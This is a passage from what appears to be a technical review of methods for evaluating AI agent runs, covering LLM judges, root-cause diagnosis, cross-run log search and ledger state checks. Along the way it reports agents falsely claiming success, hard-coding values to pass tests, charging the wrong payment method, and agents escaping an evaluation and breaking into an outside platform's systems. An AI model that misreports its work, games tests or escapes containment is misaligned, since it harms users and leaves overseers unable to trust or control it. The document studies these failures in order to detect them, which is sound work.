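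In 1,440 runs with limits, the program proved 227 violations and the judge reported 331 more. A simple text search would have found 46 of those 331, because the code appeared in a tool result even though the agent never handed it in, but it would have missed the other 285, which left no code to search for.

An expert who hadn't seen the judge's verdicts then labelled 100 runs in which the program had found no proof. The judge had flagged 50 of them, including all 36 in which the expert found a violation. The other 14 flags were false rejections. At that rate, about 240 of the 331 reported violations would be real. In an earlier set of 100 runs labelled by five experts, one or two of the experts had also flagged eight of the judge's nine false rejections. The agents could make at most 100 tool calls, so these results don't show how well a 30-call budget would work on much longer runs.

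### Do search tools improve the verdict?

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) compares direct and agentic judges on long desktop tasks. Its benchmark comes from 166 hours of recordings that people, not agents, made on Windows, macOS and Linux. The median item has 121 steps and the longest has 358.

Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording with its own instruction is a success, and the same recording with the other instruction is a failure. After review, the benchmark had 1,373 items, of which 523 were successes and 850 were failures. All but six of the failures belong to one of three types:

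- Critical mistake (273 items): the recording doesn't achieve the main goal. In one, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then colours and exports it as requested.
- Bad side effect (232 items): the recording achieves the goal but also does something unrequested that causes harm, risk or extra work, such as posting a message to a company-wide channel.
- Misunderstanding (339 items): the recording misreads a detail without causing outside harm, and a short correction would fix it.

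The direct judges received a screenshot and an action for every step in one prompt. The agentic judges started with only the recording's identifier and instructions for finding its files. They had to open a text file with the instruction and the list of actions, then choose which screenshots to view. These are the results for six of the models on the 528 hardest items:

| Model | Direct: balanced accuracy | Direct: successes accepted | Direct: failures rejected | Agentic: balanced accuracy | Agentic: successes accepted | Agentic: failures rejected |
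|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 56.4% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.7% | 65.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 85.9% | 47.2% | 69.2% | 67.4% | 71.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 93.8% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 75.3% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 95.2% | 43.9% | 64.6% | 77.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 63.0% | 57.1% | 46.8% | 61.7% | 31.9% |

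Of the eight models that Lù and colleagues tested with and without tools, only GPT-5.5 gained more than three points with them. It gained 12.3 points and judged both successful and failed runs more accurately. Qwen 3.6 27B lost 7.2 points because it rejected many more successful runs and caught only slightly more failed ones.

Lù and colleagues argue that access to tools is not enough, because a judge must also find the relevant evidence and work out what it means for the user's request. They caution that their comparison can't isolate a cause because it changes the whole agent harness, including how the judge picks screenshots and manages its context.

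The number of screenshots each judge saw may partly explain these results. With tools, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording, Qwen 3.6 27B opened six and Gemma 4 31B opened one. As a direct judge, Qwen received every screenshot, but they were shrunk and combined four to an image. Claude Opus 4.7, however, reached 76.0% with tools after opening only about eight, so the number of screenshots can't fully explain the results.

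The choice of agent harness also affects the scores, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 did better in a harness than when judging directly, while Qwen 3.6 27B did worse. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in Codex and 77.2% in OpenCode, both well above its direct score. Qwen scored 71.6% in Codex and 70.4% in OpenCode, both below its direct score. In a third harness, OpenHands, Qwen scored 51.2%, close to chance.

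For the hard set, Lù and colleagues picked items that three open models, including an older Qwen model, often got wrong as agentic judges. This could also have put Qwen at a disadvantage. Those judges mostly got the other 683 items right, which should favour tools if anything. Yet on these items Qwen 3.6 27B did slightly better without tools, at 96.0% against 93.6%, while GPT-5.5 again did better with tools, at 92.6% against 84.4%.

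Lù and colleagues also checked whether a judge could recognize the failures in their benchmark without knowing the task. They gave Qwen 3.6 27B complete recordings but withheld the instructions. The model accepted 246 of 251 successes and all 273 failures, so the failed recordings looked just as complete as the successful ones. A judge can tell them apart only by comparing the recording with the instruction. When the model had the instruction but only the last screenshot, its balanced accuracy was 49.1%, again no better than chance, because the evidence was in the middle of the run.

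Other comparisons show equally uneven gains. You et al. found no consistent advantage for agentic judges on three benchmarks, but these mostly involve choosing the better of two responses, which gives a judge little to search for. Gujjar and Li tested their own product on their company's traffic. Before they revised its rubric, it had an accuracy of 0.76 and a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.74 and 0.80 for GPT-5.4 as a direct judge. Claude Code and Codex, which could search the runs with command-line tools, scored lower than both.

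Agentic judging is also expensive. GPT-5.5 with tools cost about $0.40 per recording in the AgentHorizon test, or $4,000 for 10,000 runs. LiteTrajEval's single call to GPT-5-mini cost less than one cent per run, although on different and mostly shorter tasks. You et al. suggest using a light check where it is sufficient and searching further only when the evidence is weak. This requires the light check to detect when its evidence is weak, which is hard if the fault is silent.

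### What judges overlook

Unrequested actions are especially hard for judges to identify. In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 with tools rejected the recording and named the right type of mistake for 78% of critical mistakes and 73% of misunderstandings, but only 24% of bad side effects. No other agentic judge exceeded 13% on side effects. In some of the misses, the judge may have rejected the recording but chosen the wrong label. But Claude Opus 4.7 did accept a recording in which someone posted a message to the wrong Slack channel. A judge that searches only for evidence of the requested result can miss an extra message like this. It should also list every action that changed something and check whether the user requested it.

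Judges may also favour longer runs, or miss a wrong value in a tool call. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, calls these faults trajectory-length bias and argument blindness and proposes a way to measure them. A program damages a copy of a correct run, for example by changing one argument or adding redundant steps, and the judge chooses between the copy and the original. KC reports results only for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judging ordinary text rather than agent runs. It preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 7.5% of cases in English and 25% in Hindi. It is unclear whether current judges favour padded runs to a similar degree.

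There is better evidence on wrong tool-call arguments. *AgentProcessBench* lists overlooked tool-call errors among the common failures of its judges. Whether a judge notices wrong arguments depends partly on its instructions. Mohammadi's step judge missed invented arguments only when it was told to judge the reply instead of each step.

Automated checks are also weak at catching faults that emerge only from comparing several turns. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of conversations, people found nine recurring problems and the automated check caught two. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the check caught none. The check was better at catching problems visible in a single turn, such as a reply in the wrong language, than problems that required comparing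 turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered.

Most of this was due to the rubric and the release check rather than the judge. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them concerned the cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The check that could block a release didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword, which shows what the notes were about but not how many were correct. Even so, a better search tool would not have helped this team unless the rubric had a category for such bugs and the release check used the judge's scores.

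## Finding where a run went wrong and what recurs across runs

When a run fails, the developer still has to find out what to fix. A state check that finds a refund of $95 instead of the expected $85 proves that the run failed, but it doesn't show why the agent paid $95.

### One wrong refund, four possible causes

Suppose a customer returns a pair of headphones that cost $100. The shop keeps 15% of the price on electronics and 5% on accessories. The customer also asks about several other orders, so the run is long:

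- Step 9: the agent looks up the fee for accessories instead of electronics, and the tool correctly returns 5%.
- Step 60: the context window fills up, and the summary keeps "restocking fee 5%".
- Step 212: the agent checks eligibility on the right order, and the check passes.
- Step 240: the agent refunds $95, and the payment tool reports success.
- After the run: the state check finds $95 instead of $85 and fails the run.

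The failure becomes visible at step 240, but the agent's arithmetic there was correct for the fee it had. The root cause is the first step at which a failed run departed from a correct one, here step 9. A developer who blamed step 240 might tell the agent to double-check every amount, but the agent would check them against the wrong fee in its summary. Searching for error messages wouldn't help either, because no tool returned one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty with agents, which can carry on for many steps after a bad decision, whereas ordinary software often stops with an error at the point of failure.

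The same $95 refund could also have had other causes, each with a different fix:

| What happened | Where the fault lies | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up the fee for accessories | Model | The model's training or instructions |
| The policy tool returned every fee, but the software around the model cut the result off after the first | Agent harness | The limit on tool results |
| The policy service returned an outdated fee | Environment | The service's data |
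| The fee on electronics had dropped to 5%, but the state check still expected $85 | Grader | The expected amount |

Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort failures in this way in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*. Their categories come from *Model or Harness?*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers at Scale AI. Each diagnosis includes the two components that were interacting when the run first went wrong, the one at fault and the type of failure. They also tell the judge that a broken environment or an incorrect grader remains the cause even if the agent then handled the problem clumsily.

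*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the grader and the environment before blaming the agent. One way to do this is to repeat the task with only one part changed. If a different model also refunds $95 when it uses the same policy service, the fault more likely lies in the service or the grader.

### What counts as the root cause

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the root cause of a failed run as its earliest decisive step. A step is decisive if replacing its action with a correct one, and letting the later steps follow from that change, would have made the run succeed. In the headphones run, the root cause is step 9. Step 240 is also decisive, because paying $85 there would have saved the run, but it comes later.

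*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical failure as the earliest one from which the agent never recovers. If the agent had looked up the right fee at step 150, its mistake at step 9 would not count. The two definitions usually lead to the same step, but people who apply them can disagree. In one run from Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset, the label marks a failure that the system later overcame by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. *AgentRx* places the critical failure later, where the system made up a file path.

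A failed run may contain many mistakes, so finding one is not enough. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents share web and file tasks. Labelling all 170 runs in their dataset took 62.5 hours. The three experts who labelled the Who&When dataset were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first-round labels.

Models were bad at finding errors in agent runs in 2025. Who&When contains failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step, and step accuracy fell close to zero on runs of 93 to 130 steps. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 841 labelled errors from 148 runs by web-research and coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, gave both the right type and location for 18.3% of the errors in research runs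 and 5% in coding runs.

AgentRx, which the previous section compared with LiteTrajEval, gives the judge more information. It writes checks based on the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run so far, then tests each step and gives the judge a list of violations with the evidence for each. In one run, the agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a check that recounted the options in the tool result and got a different number. A similar check on the headphones run could compare the category in the fee lookup with the category on the order.

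### Continual Search

Raj and colleagues argue that a judge often settles on the first plausible explanation and leaves much of a long record unread. Their method, Continual Search, keeps an agentic judge working on the same run for four turns. When the record consists of separate files, the turns go as follows:

1. The judge reads what it chooses and gives a diagnosis.
2. A new instruction tells it to treat that diagnosis as untested, work out the cause again from the start and keep whichever answer has better evidence.
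3. It receives a list of the files it hasn't opened and must open all of them. It may change its answer only to an earlier cause, supported by an exact quotation.
4. It opens whatever is still unread, under the same rule, and gives its final answer.

The judge's instructions vary with the task. When it must list every error in a single-file record, it is told in later turns to look again at the parts it covered least. When it must name one step, it checks whether a later step fixed each suspected mistake and whether the mistake led to the final failure.

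The control condition, Passive Continuation, starts from the same first answer. For the next three turns, the judge receives only the instruction "Reconsider and reverify your current answer" and the required format. This shows whether extra turns help by themselves, but not which part of Continual Search matters, because the control also lacks the list of unread files and the rule about changing answers.

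Raj and colleagues used four existing test sets and built a fifth, MegaRCA-Mix, which contains 50 failed runs by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a wide mix of tasks. People labelled the first consequential error in each run. Besides the trajectory, the judge can read the run's configuration, system logs, grader output and leftover files.

| Test set | Runs | Median length in tokens | What the score measures |
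|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 50 | 286,000 | Overlap with the accepted types of cause |
| TRAIL | 148 | 100,000 | Right types of error (weighted F1) |
| TELBench (research agents) | 33 | 39,000 | Exact location of the first harmful error |
| AgentRx (retail tasks only) | 29 | 7,200 | Exact critical step |
| Who&When (part) | 126 | 2,400 | Exact decisive step |

On MegaRCA-Mix, the score for one run is 2|A ∩ B| ÷ (|A| + |B|), where A is the set of cause types the judge named and B is an accepted set. If B has two types and the judge names one of them and nothing else, it scores 2 × 1 ÷ 3, or 0.67. If people accepted several sets for a run, the highest score counts. The reported F1 is the average over all runs, so an F1 of 0.6 doesn't mean the judge found the right step in 60% of runs.

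| Test set | First answer: GPT-5.5 | First answer: Opus 4.8 | Control: GPT-5.5 | Control: Opus 4.8 | Continual Search: GPT-5.5 | Continual Search: Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 0.356 | 0.471 | 0.569 | 0.479 | 0.569 | 0.608 |
| TRAIL | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.459 | 0.488 | 0.494 | 0.543 |
| TELBench | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.212 | 0.091 | 0.242 | 0.152 |
| AgentRx | 0.310 | 0.414 | 0.345 | 0.379 | 0.241 | 0.379 |
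| Who&When | 0.516 | 0.373 | 0.492 | 0.349 | 0.437 | 0.349 |

On MegaRCA-Mix, Opus 4.8 clearly benefited from the Continual Search instructions, since only asking it to reconsider raised its score by just 0.008. GPT-5.5 did as well when asked to reconsider as it did with the instructions, so the extra turns can account for its whole gain. Opus 4.8 had inspected 70.5% of the relevant kinds of evidence after its first turn, and this rose to 75.6% when it was asked to reconsider and 98.5% with Continual Search. GPT-5.5 may have responded differently to the vague request to reconsider, going back to unread files without being told to, but Raj and colleagues give these figures only for Opus 4.8.

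In one run, the judge misdiagnosed a failure until it read the environment's files. A user had asked an agent to schedule a film production day, email a friend about it and reschedule if the friend couldn't come. The agent waited for a reply, received nothing and stopped. After two turns, the judge blamed the model for giving up too soon, because a 180-second wait had returned after about three seconds. On the third turn, it opened the configuration file and the console log and found that the environment ran on simulated time. The agent had waited the full 180 simulated seconds, but the environment had failed to deliver the reply. A developer acting on the earlier diagnosis would have tried to make the agent wait longer instead of fixing the environment.

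The evidence for Continual Search is strongest on TRAIL. Raj and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on it four times, and Continual Search beat the control each time, by 0.021 to 0.064 in weighted F1. The TELBench evidence is much weaker, because there were only 33 runs and the lead over the control comes from one extra correct answer for GPT-5.5 and two for Opus 4.8.

The gains also don't keep growing as records get longer. When Raj and colleagues split MegaRCA-Mix, TRAIL and TELBench into thirds by size, Opus 4.8's scores fell as records grew, with or without Continual Search. Its final score was no better than its first in the largest third of TELBench or of MegaRCA-Mix, where the median record was 3.4 megabytes. Getting the judge to read more helps with moderately long records, but something other than how much it reads limits its scores on the longest ones.

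### Votes, panels and costs

Asking several judges and taking a vote also takes more computation than a single answer, so Raj and colleagues tested two versions on TRAIL. In self-consistency, one model diagnosed each run four times from scratch. In the other version, four different models voted.

| Method | Opus 4.8: weighted F1 | Opus 4.8: cost per run | GPT-5.5: weighted F1 | GPT-5.5: cost per run |
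|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.482 | $1.59 | 0.429 | $2.22 |
| Self-consistency | 0.430 | $6.52 | 0.383 | $8.65 |
| Panel of four models | 0.431 | $4.73 | 0.431 | $4.73 |
| Continual Search | 0.543 | $3.43 | 0.494 | $5.83 |

Raj and colleagues attribute the difference to evidence. Each independent judge starts from the beginning, so none builds on what another found, and a vote can't recover something they all missed. Mohammadi's majority vote had the same problem. Voting may also have hurt the results because TRAIL requires a list of every error. If only one judge in four spots an error, a majority vote drops it, whereas Continual Search adds it to the list.

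Continual Search costs more than twice as much as a single answer. With Opus 4.8, it costs $3.43 a run, or $34,300 to diagnose 10,000 runs, so a team would probably use it only on failures it has already picked out. A bigger model isn't necessarily worth the extra money. With Continual Search on TRAIL, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.505 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.498, and Sonnet 5 cost about 64% as much.

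### Short runs and uncertain labels

On the two sets with short runs, the judge had usually read everything by the end of its first turn. More turns could add little new evidence, but they could still lead the judge to abandon a correct answer. GPT-5.5 fell from 65 correct answers out of 126 to 55 on Who&When, and from 9 out of 29 to 7 on AgentRx. Opus 4.8 lost three correct answers on Who&When and one on AgentRx, and it lost the same numbers in the control condition, so repeated questioning is enough to explain its drop. Stopping the questions once the judge has read the whole record would be a sensible precaution.

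Even the best scores are low. TRAIL's stricter measure counts a labelled error only if the judge gives both its type and its location. After four turns, GPT-5.5 did this for 20.7% of errors and Opus 4.8 for 15.2%. On TELBench, GPT-5.5 found the first harmful error in 8 of 33 runs.

Some of the mismatches may come from the labels rather than the judge. Raj and colleagues suspect that the categories overlap and acknowledge that people make mistakes when labelling enormous logs. Many of the models' reasoning traces are also hidden, so the real first error may not appear in the record. A low score could therefore mean that the judge was wrong, that the label was wrong or that both were defensible.

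Raj and colleagues also tested how well Opus 4.8 recognised failures caused by the benchmark itself, such as a grader that contradicts the instructions. On its first turn it caught 5% of them. After one more turn it caught 50%, without wrongly blaming the benchmark for any other failure. A specialised auditing tool caught 83%, but only 51% of its reports were correct. The second-turn result gave Continual Search a slightly higher F1 than the auditing tool (0.67 against 0.63), but a team trying to find as many broken tasks as possible might prefer the tool and check its reports by hand.

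### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

Even a judge that reads everything can show only that a mistake came before a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that showing the mistake caused the failure requires an experiment. The developer restores the run to a saved point, corrects only the suspected mistake and lets the agent continue. For the headphones refund, the developer would go back to step 9, supply the correct fee and see whether the agent pays $85. Because an agent's behaviour varies, the developer should run the original and corrected versions several times each.

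*ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When built by adding one error to each successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The dataset has 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. These labels are much more reliable than a reader's opinion of what went wrong, but the runs average only 7.5 steps, so they show little about how to find an error in a long run.

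Replay also depends on restoring the run accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They saved it at 24 points, confirmed by checksum that the restored copies were identical, and then had a fixed program continue from each point in both the live run and the copies. The copies diverged from the live run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

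The saved copy had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched the live run. Before the fix, the copies had agreed with one another and so had the final grades, so only a step-by-step comparison with the live run could reveal the problem. A real payment service is harder to work with because a developer usually can't return it to an earlier state.

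### Searching many runs for the same fault

A single diagnosis may be wrong or describe something that never happens again. Patterns across many runs can be more reliable. Zhang and colleagues' three diagnostic methods each identified the exact step where the run went wrong in fewer than 10% of the Magentic-One runs. Yet each method most often attributed failure to the web-browsing agent, as the human labels did. Looking for patterns works only if the mistaken diagnoses don't all identify the same cause.

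Suppose the shop has 10,000 refund runs and 400 of them failed the state check. A developer could start by reading 40 of the failures and noting the first wrong step in each. Perhaps 12 of the notes describe a fee lookup for the wrong kind of product. Barke and colleagues built their categories similarly. They reused an existing description where it fitted, merged related ones and continued until new runs stopped producing new kinds of failure. A model can do the first round of grouping, but someone still has to read samples from each group, because runs with similar wording may have different causes.

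The developer then turns the suspicion into a precise criterion, such as "the category in the fee lookup differs from the category on the order", and applies it to all 10,000 runs. Suppose it matches 120 of the 400 failed runs (30%) and 96 of the 9,600 passing runs (1%). Those 96 runs contain the same fault, but they passed because the wrong category happened to have the same fee as the right one.

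If a model applies the criterion, the count needs checking. Suppose a person reviews 50 of the 216 matches and finds that 45 are correct. About 194 of the 216 are then probably real. Reviewing matches can't reveal cases the model missed, so the person also reviews 200 runs it didn't flag and finds two. That rate suggests about 98 missed cases among all 9,784 unflagged runs, although two examples are so few that the true number could be anywhere from about 12 to 350.

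METR, an independent evaluator, had to search a record like this in August 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Raj and colleagues, investigators went through more than 70,000 agent messages and files to work out the order of events. They needed several passes, and in each new one they found evidence they had missed before.

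### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found in its logs

Docent, a tool made by the research lab Transluce, uses a language model to search thousands of runs for a behaviour the user describes. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, includes a viewer for reading runs.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used Docent on part of a collection of 21,730 runs. They began with simple questions about problems such as broken instructions and failed tool calls. After seeing the results, they rewrote most of the questions as detailed decision rules. GPT-5 then applied the rules to 1,634 runs from three benchmarks: AssistantBench (web tasks), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench. The table gives the share of failed and successful runs in which GPT-5 found each problem.

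| Problem | AssistantBench: failed / successful | SciCode: failed / successful | CORE-Bench: failed / successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 67% / 45% | 11% / 0% | 63% / 28% |
| Failed in using a tool | 32% / 25% | 98% / 100% | 90% / 84% |
| Hit a barrier in the environment | 56% / 2% | 44% / 28% | 40% / 11% |

Tool errors occurred in every successful SciCode run and nearly all failed ones, so someone who read only the failed runs might conclude that the errors caused the failures. Runs counted as successful if they passed at least one subtask, since agents rarely completed a whole SciCode task.

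The most striking contrast, 56% against 2% for barriers on AssistantBench, comes largely from the definition of a barrier, which covered runs that ended without a final answer for reasons such as a browser crash. A run without an answer can hardly succeed, so the gap is weak evidence of how much harm crashes do compared with other problems.

Some behaviours were more common in successful runs. On CORE-Bench, agents that recovered from a failed search for a file succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 10% for the rest. On AssistantBench, agents that checked their results against a second source succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 55% for those that didn't. After adjusting for the benchmark, model, task and length of the run, Kapoor and colleagues found that checking was associated with 1.87 times the odds of success. Telling an agent to check its work might not help as much, because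 an agent may be more likely to check when it already has a good answer. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that settling such questions would require replaying runs with the errors corrected, which they couldn't afford to do.

People who reviewed samples of the flagged runs agreed with 87% of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench and with all 31 flags for checking results on CORE-Bench. They didn't measure how many cases Docent missed, because that would have meant reading long runs it hadn't flagged.

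The make-up of a test set can also create a pattern. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of successful attacks on agents in ActBench, a safety benchmark, came through a response from an outside service. But 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the high share of successful attacks doesn't by itself show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. After adjustment for the type of attack and the targeted behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data showed no clear difference.

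Kapoor and colleagues' search also uncovered behaviour that could not be seen from the benchmark scores. In eight cases, an AssistantBench agent came across the correct answer online, sometimes in the benchmark's own published data, although in at least two of them it did not use the answer. Some SciCode agents wrote fixed values into their programs to pass the tests. In a simulated airline task, an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the customer's budget was $1,000. The benchmark gives that run a score of zero, the same as a run in which the agent does nothing.

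The most serious problem the log search found was in an agent supplied with *τ-bench*. Some of the worked examples in its prompt were actual tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard its scores. The leak could only have raised those scores, so a search confined to failed runs might have missed it.

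## Checking the agent's actions against system state

The evaluation harness has to check the shop's ledger as well as the trajectory, because the trajectory alone can't prove that the customer got the right amount of money. The harness can then compare what the agent requested, what the payment service did, what the agent saw afterwards and what it told the customer.

### A refund paid twice

Suppose a customer returns an item that cost $100, and the agent correctly requests a refund of $85 on order 1042. The service issues the refund, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sends the request again.

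| What the agent requested | What the payment service did | What the agent saw |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $85 on order 1042 | Paid $85 | A timeout error |
| Refund $85 on order 1042 | Paid another $85 | "Success: $85 refunded" |

The agent then tells the customer that it has refunded $85. This matches the only confirmation it received, but the ledger shows something else:

| Ledger row for order 1042 | Before the run | After the run |
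|---|---|---|
| Customer's payment | +$100 | +$100 |
| First refund | No row | −$85 |
| Second refund | No row | −$85 |
| Balance | $100 | −$70 |

The balance should be $15. A state check that only looks for an $85 refund would pass this run, while one that requires exactly one refund would fail it. The agent could have avoided the second refund by checking the order's refunds before trying again. The shop could also have prevented it by attaching a unique key to the refund request, since many payment services ignore a repeated request with the same key.

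### What agents do after an unclear reply

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a similar position. They ran 15 open-weight models on 24 invented tasks. Twelve of the tasks require the agent to change something, for example by issuing a refund, booking a train or posting an invoice. In one version of these 12 tasks, the first call to the key operation returns a status such as "pending" and a message that the result is not yet confirmed.

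Each model does this version twice and gets the same unclear reply both times, but the operation has taken effect in only one of the runs. An agent that always retries will duplicate the effect in that run, and one that never retries will leave the task unfinished in the other. Looking up the record before deciding whether to retry works in both.

With clear replies, the models completed 70 of 180 runs. With unclear replies, they completed 67 of 180 when the operation had taken effect and only 14 of 180 when it had not. Zhu and colleagues then sorted the 310 runs in which the agent received the unclear reply by what it successfully did next:

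| First successful follow-up | Operation had taken effect | Operation had not taken effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the affected record | 33 runs | 30 runs |
| Retried the operation | 5 runs | 7 runs |
| Neither | 119 runs | 116 runs |

In the last row, the agents completed 52 of the 119 tasks where the operation had taken effect and none of the 116 where it had not. At most 17 of the 157 runs in which the operation had taken effect contained a duplicate. For these models, an unclear reply led to an unfinished task much more often than to a double payment.

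The two strongest models each completed 11 of the 12 tasks with clear replies, but of the 24 runs with unclear replies, one completed 11 and the other 12. Each model had only one run per version of a task, and Zhu and colleagues devised the sorting after seeing the results. All the models were small enough to run on a single computer, so the best current models may check more often.

### Claims of success in failed runs

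In the double refund, the agent's report was wrong because a confirmation never arrived. Agents also claim success when nothing they have seen supports it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for such claims in 9,876 public τ²-bench runs by eight families of models. The final state was wrong in 1,730 runs. In 616 of those (36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs), the agent's last message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and no admission of a problem.

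False claims made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the system's state. That may explain the low figure, but Advani cautions that telecom is a single domain and may differ in other ways. A program assigned the labels from the wording of the last message, and a person who checked 100 of the false-claim labels agreed with 92. The program didn't compare each claim with the database, so the count may include runs in which the agent truthfully reported one action and got another wrong.

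Advani avoided this problem with a second benchmark, AppWorld, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry (76%), the agent had recorded "success". These runs came from GPT-4o and other models of its time, and Advani left out agent designs that always record "success".

*Claw-Eval*, a benchmark of office and media tasks, gives a much lower figure. It used a model to assign one main cause to each of 648 cases in which an agent failed the same task three times. In 2.5% of cases, the main cause was that the agent reported an action it never took, and in another 14.2% it was that the agent declared the task complete without attempting required steps. The figures differ partly because *Claw-Eval* counts only the main cause of each case, while Advani counts every failed run that ends with a claim of success.

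Judges that read the trajectory did badly at detecting false claims of success. Advani tested five models with several prompts and measured AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and are now well behind the best models.

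A simple classifier trained on word counts scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false claims and the best judge caught 13%, though half of the classifier's flags were wrong. The classifier also learns the vocabulary of one domain, so its score fell to between 0.67 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. A shop could use the classifier to choose which runs to check first, but the shop would still need to check the ledger to confirm whether the customer got the refund.

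Coding agents make similar claims, and the evidence needed to refute them varies:

- *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended with a misleading report. The trajectory is enough to expose these reports, because it shows which files the agent opened.
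- In a case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an agent confirmed that all ten parts of a task were complete and working. The user then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column. Only a check of the database or a test of the feature would have revealed this.
- In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The branch existed, but in the wrong repository. A check that looked only for a branch with the right name might have passed this run.

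### How a state check works

A state check has four steps:

1. **Set a known starting state.** The harness loads the same customers, orders and ledger rows before every run.
2. **Record what happened.** It takes a snapshot of the records before and after the run, or keeps an audit log, which is a list of every request the service received.
3. **Test for the required result.** A program compares the final records with a complete target state or with a list of conditions, such as "order 1042 has exactly one refund, for $85".
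4. **Test that nothing else changed.** The program lists every difference between the two snapshots and fails the run if any of them is neither required nor allowed.

The last two steps fit into one formula. If D is the set of changes the program found, R the changes the task requires and A the other changes it allows, such as new timestamps, the run passes when

R ⊆ D ⊆ R ∪ A

The first half means that every required change happened, and the second half means that no forbidden change happened. In the double refund, D contains a second refund that is in neither R nor A, so the run fails.

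A check that tests only whether an agent avoided forbidden actions would pass an agent that does nothing. One small model in *AGIBenchmark* often wrote its tool calls in a format the software couldn't read. It completed none of the 24 tasks with clear replies, yet it passed every rule about forbidden actions.

In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the method to real Mac applications, including calendar, email, reminders and notes. Before accepting a task, they build its starting state twice from scratch and check that the two snapshots match. For files, the snapshot is a hash, a short code computed from each file's path and contents, so any edit changes it. For notes, the snapshot records only titles, so an agent could rewrite a note's text without changing the snapshot. A check for unwanted changes therefore needs to cover the contents too.

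The check should read the application itself, as one run shows. An agent had to prepare a briefing on competitors, add events to the calendar and save a note. The briefing was good, but the agent wrote the events to a calendar file and the note to a text file. Both files described the right result, yet the agent had added nothing to the user's calendar or notes application.

Liang and colleagues also tried replacing the real changes with text descriptions of them. On the same 40 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 59.8 to 66.7 and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 59.7 to 64.6. The largest differences were in 7 of the 80 pairs of runs, where execution had failed and the text version scored 77 points higher on average. Each model did each task once, so chance may account for part of the gap.

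### τ-bench's final-state comparison

*τ-bench* (2024) and its successors compare the final database with a complete target state. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the task writer provides a reference sequence of tool calls, and running those calls produces the target state. The comparison automatically catches unwanted changes, such as an extra refund, because they make the final database differ from the target.

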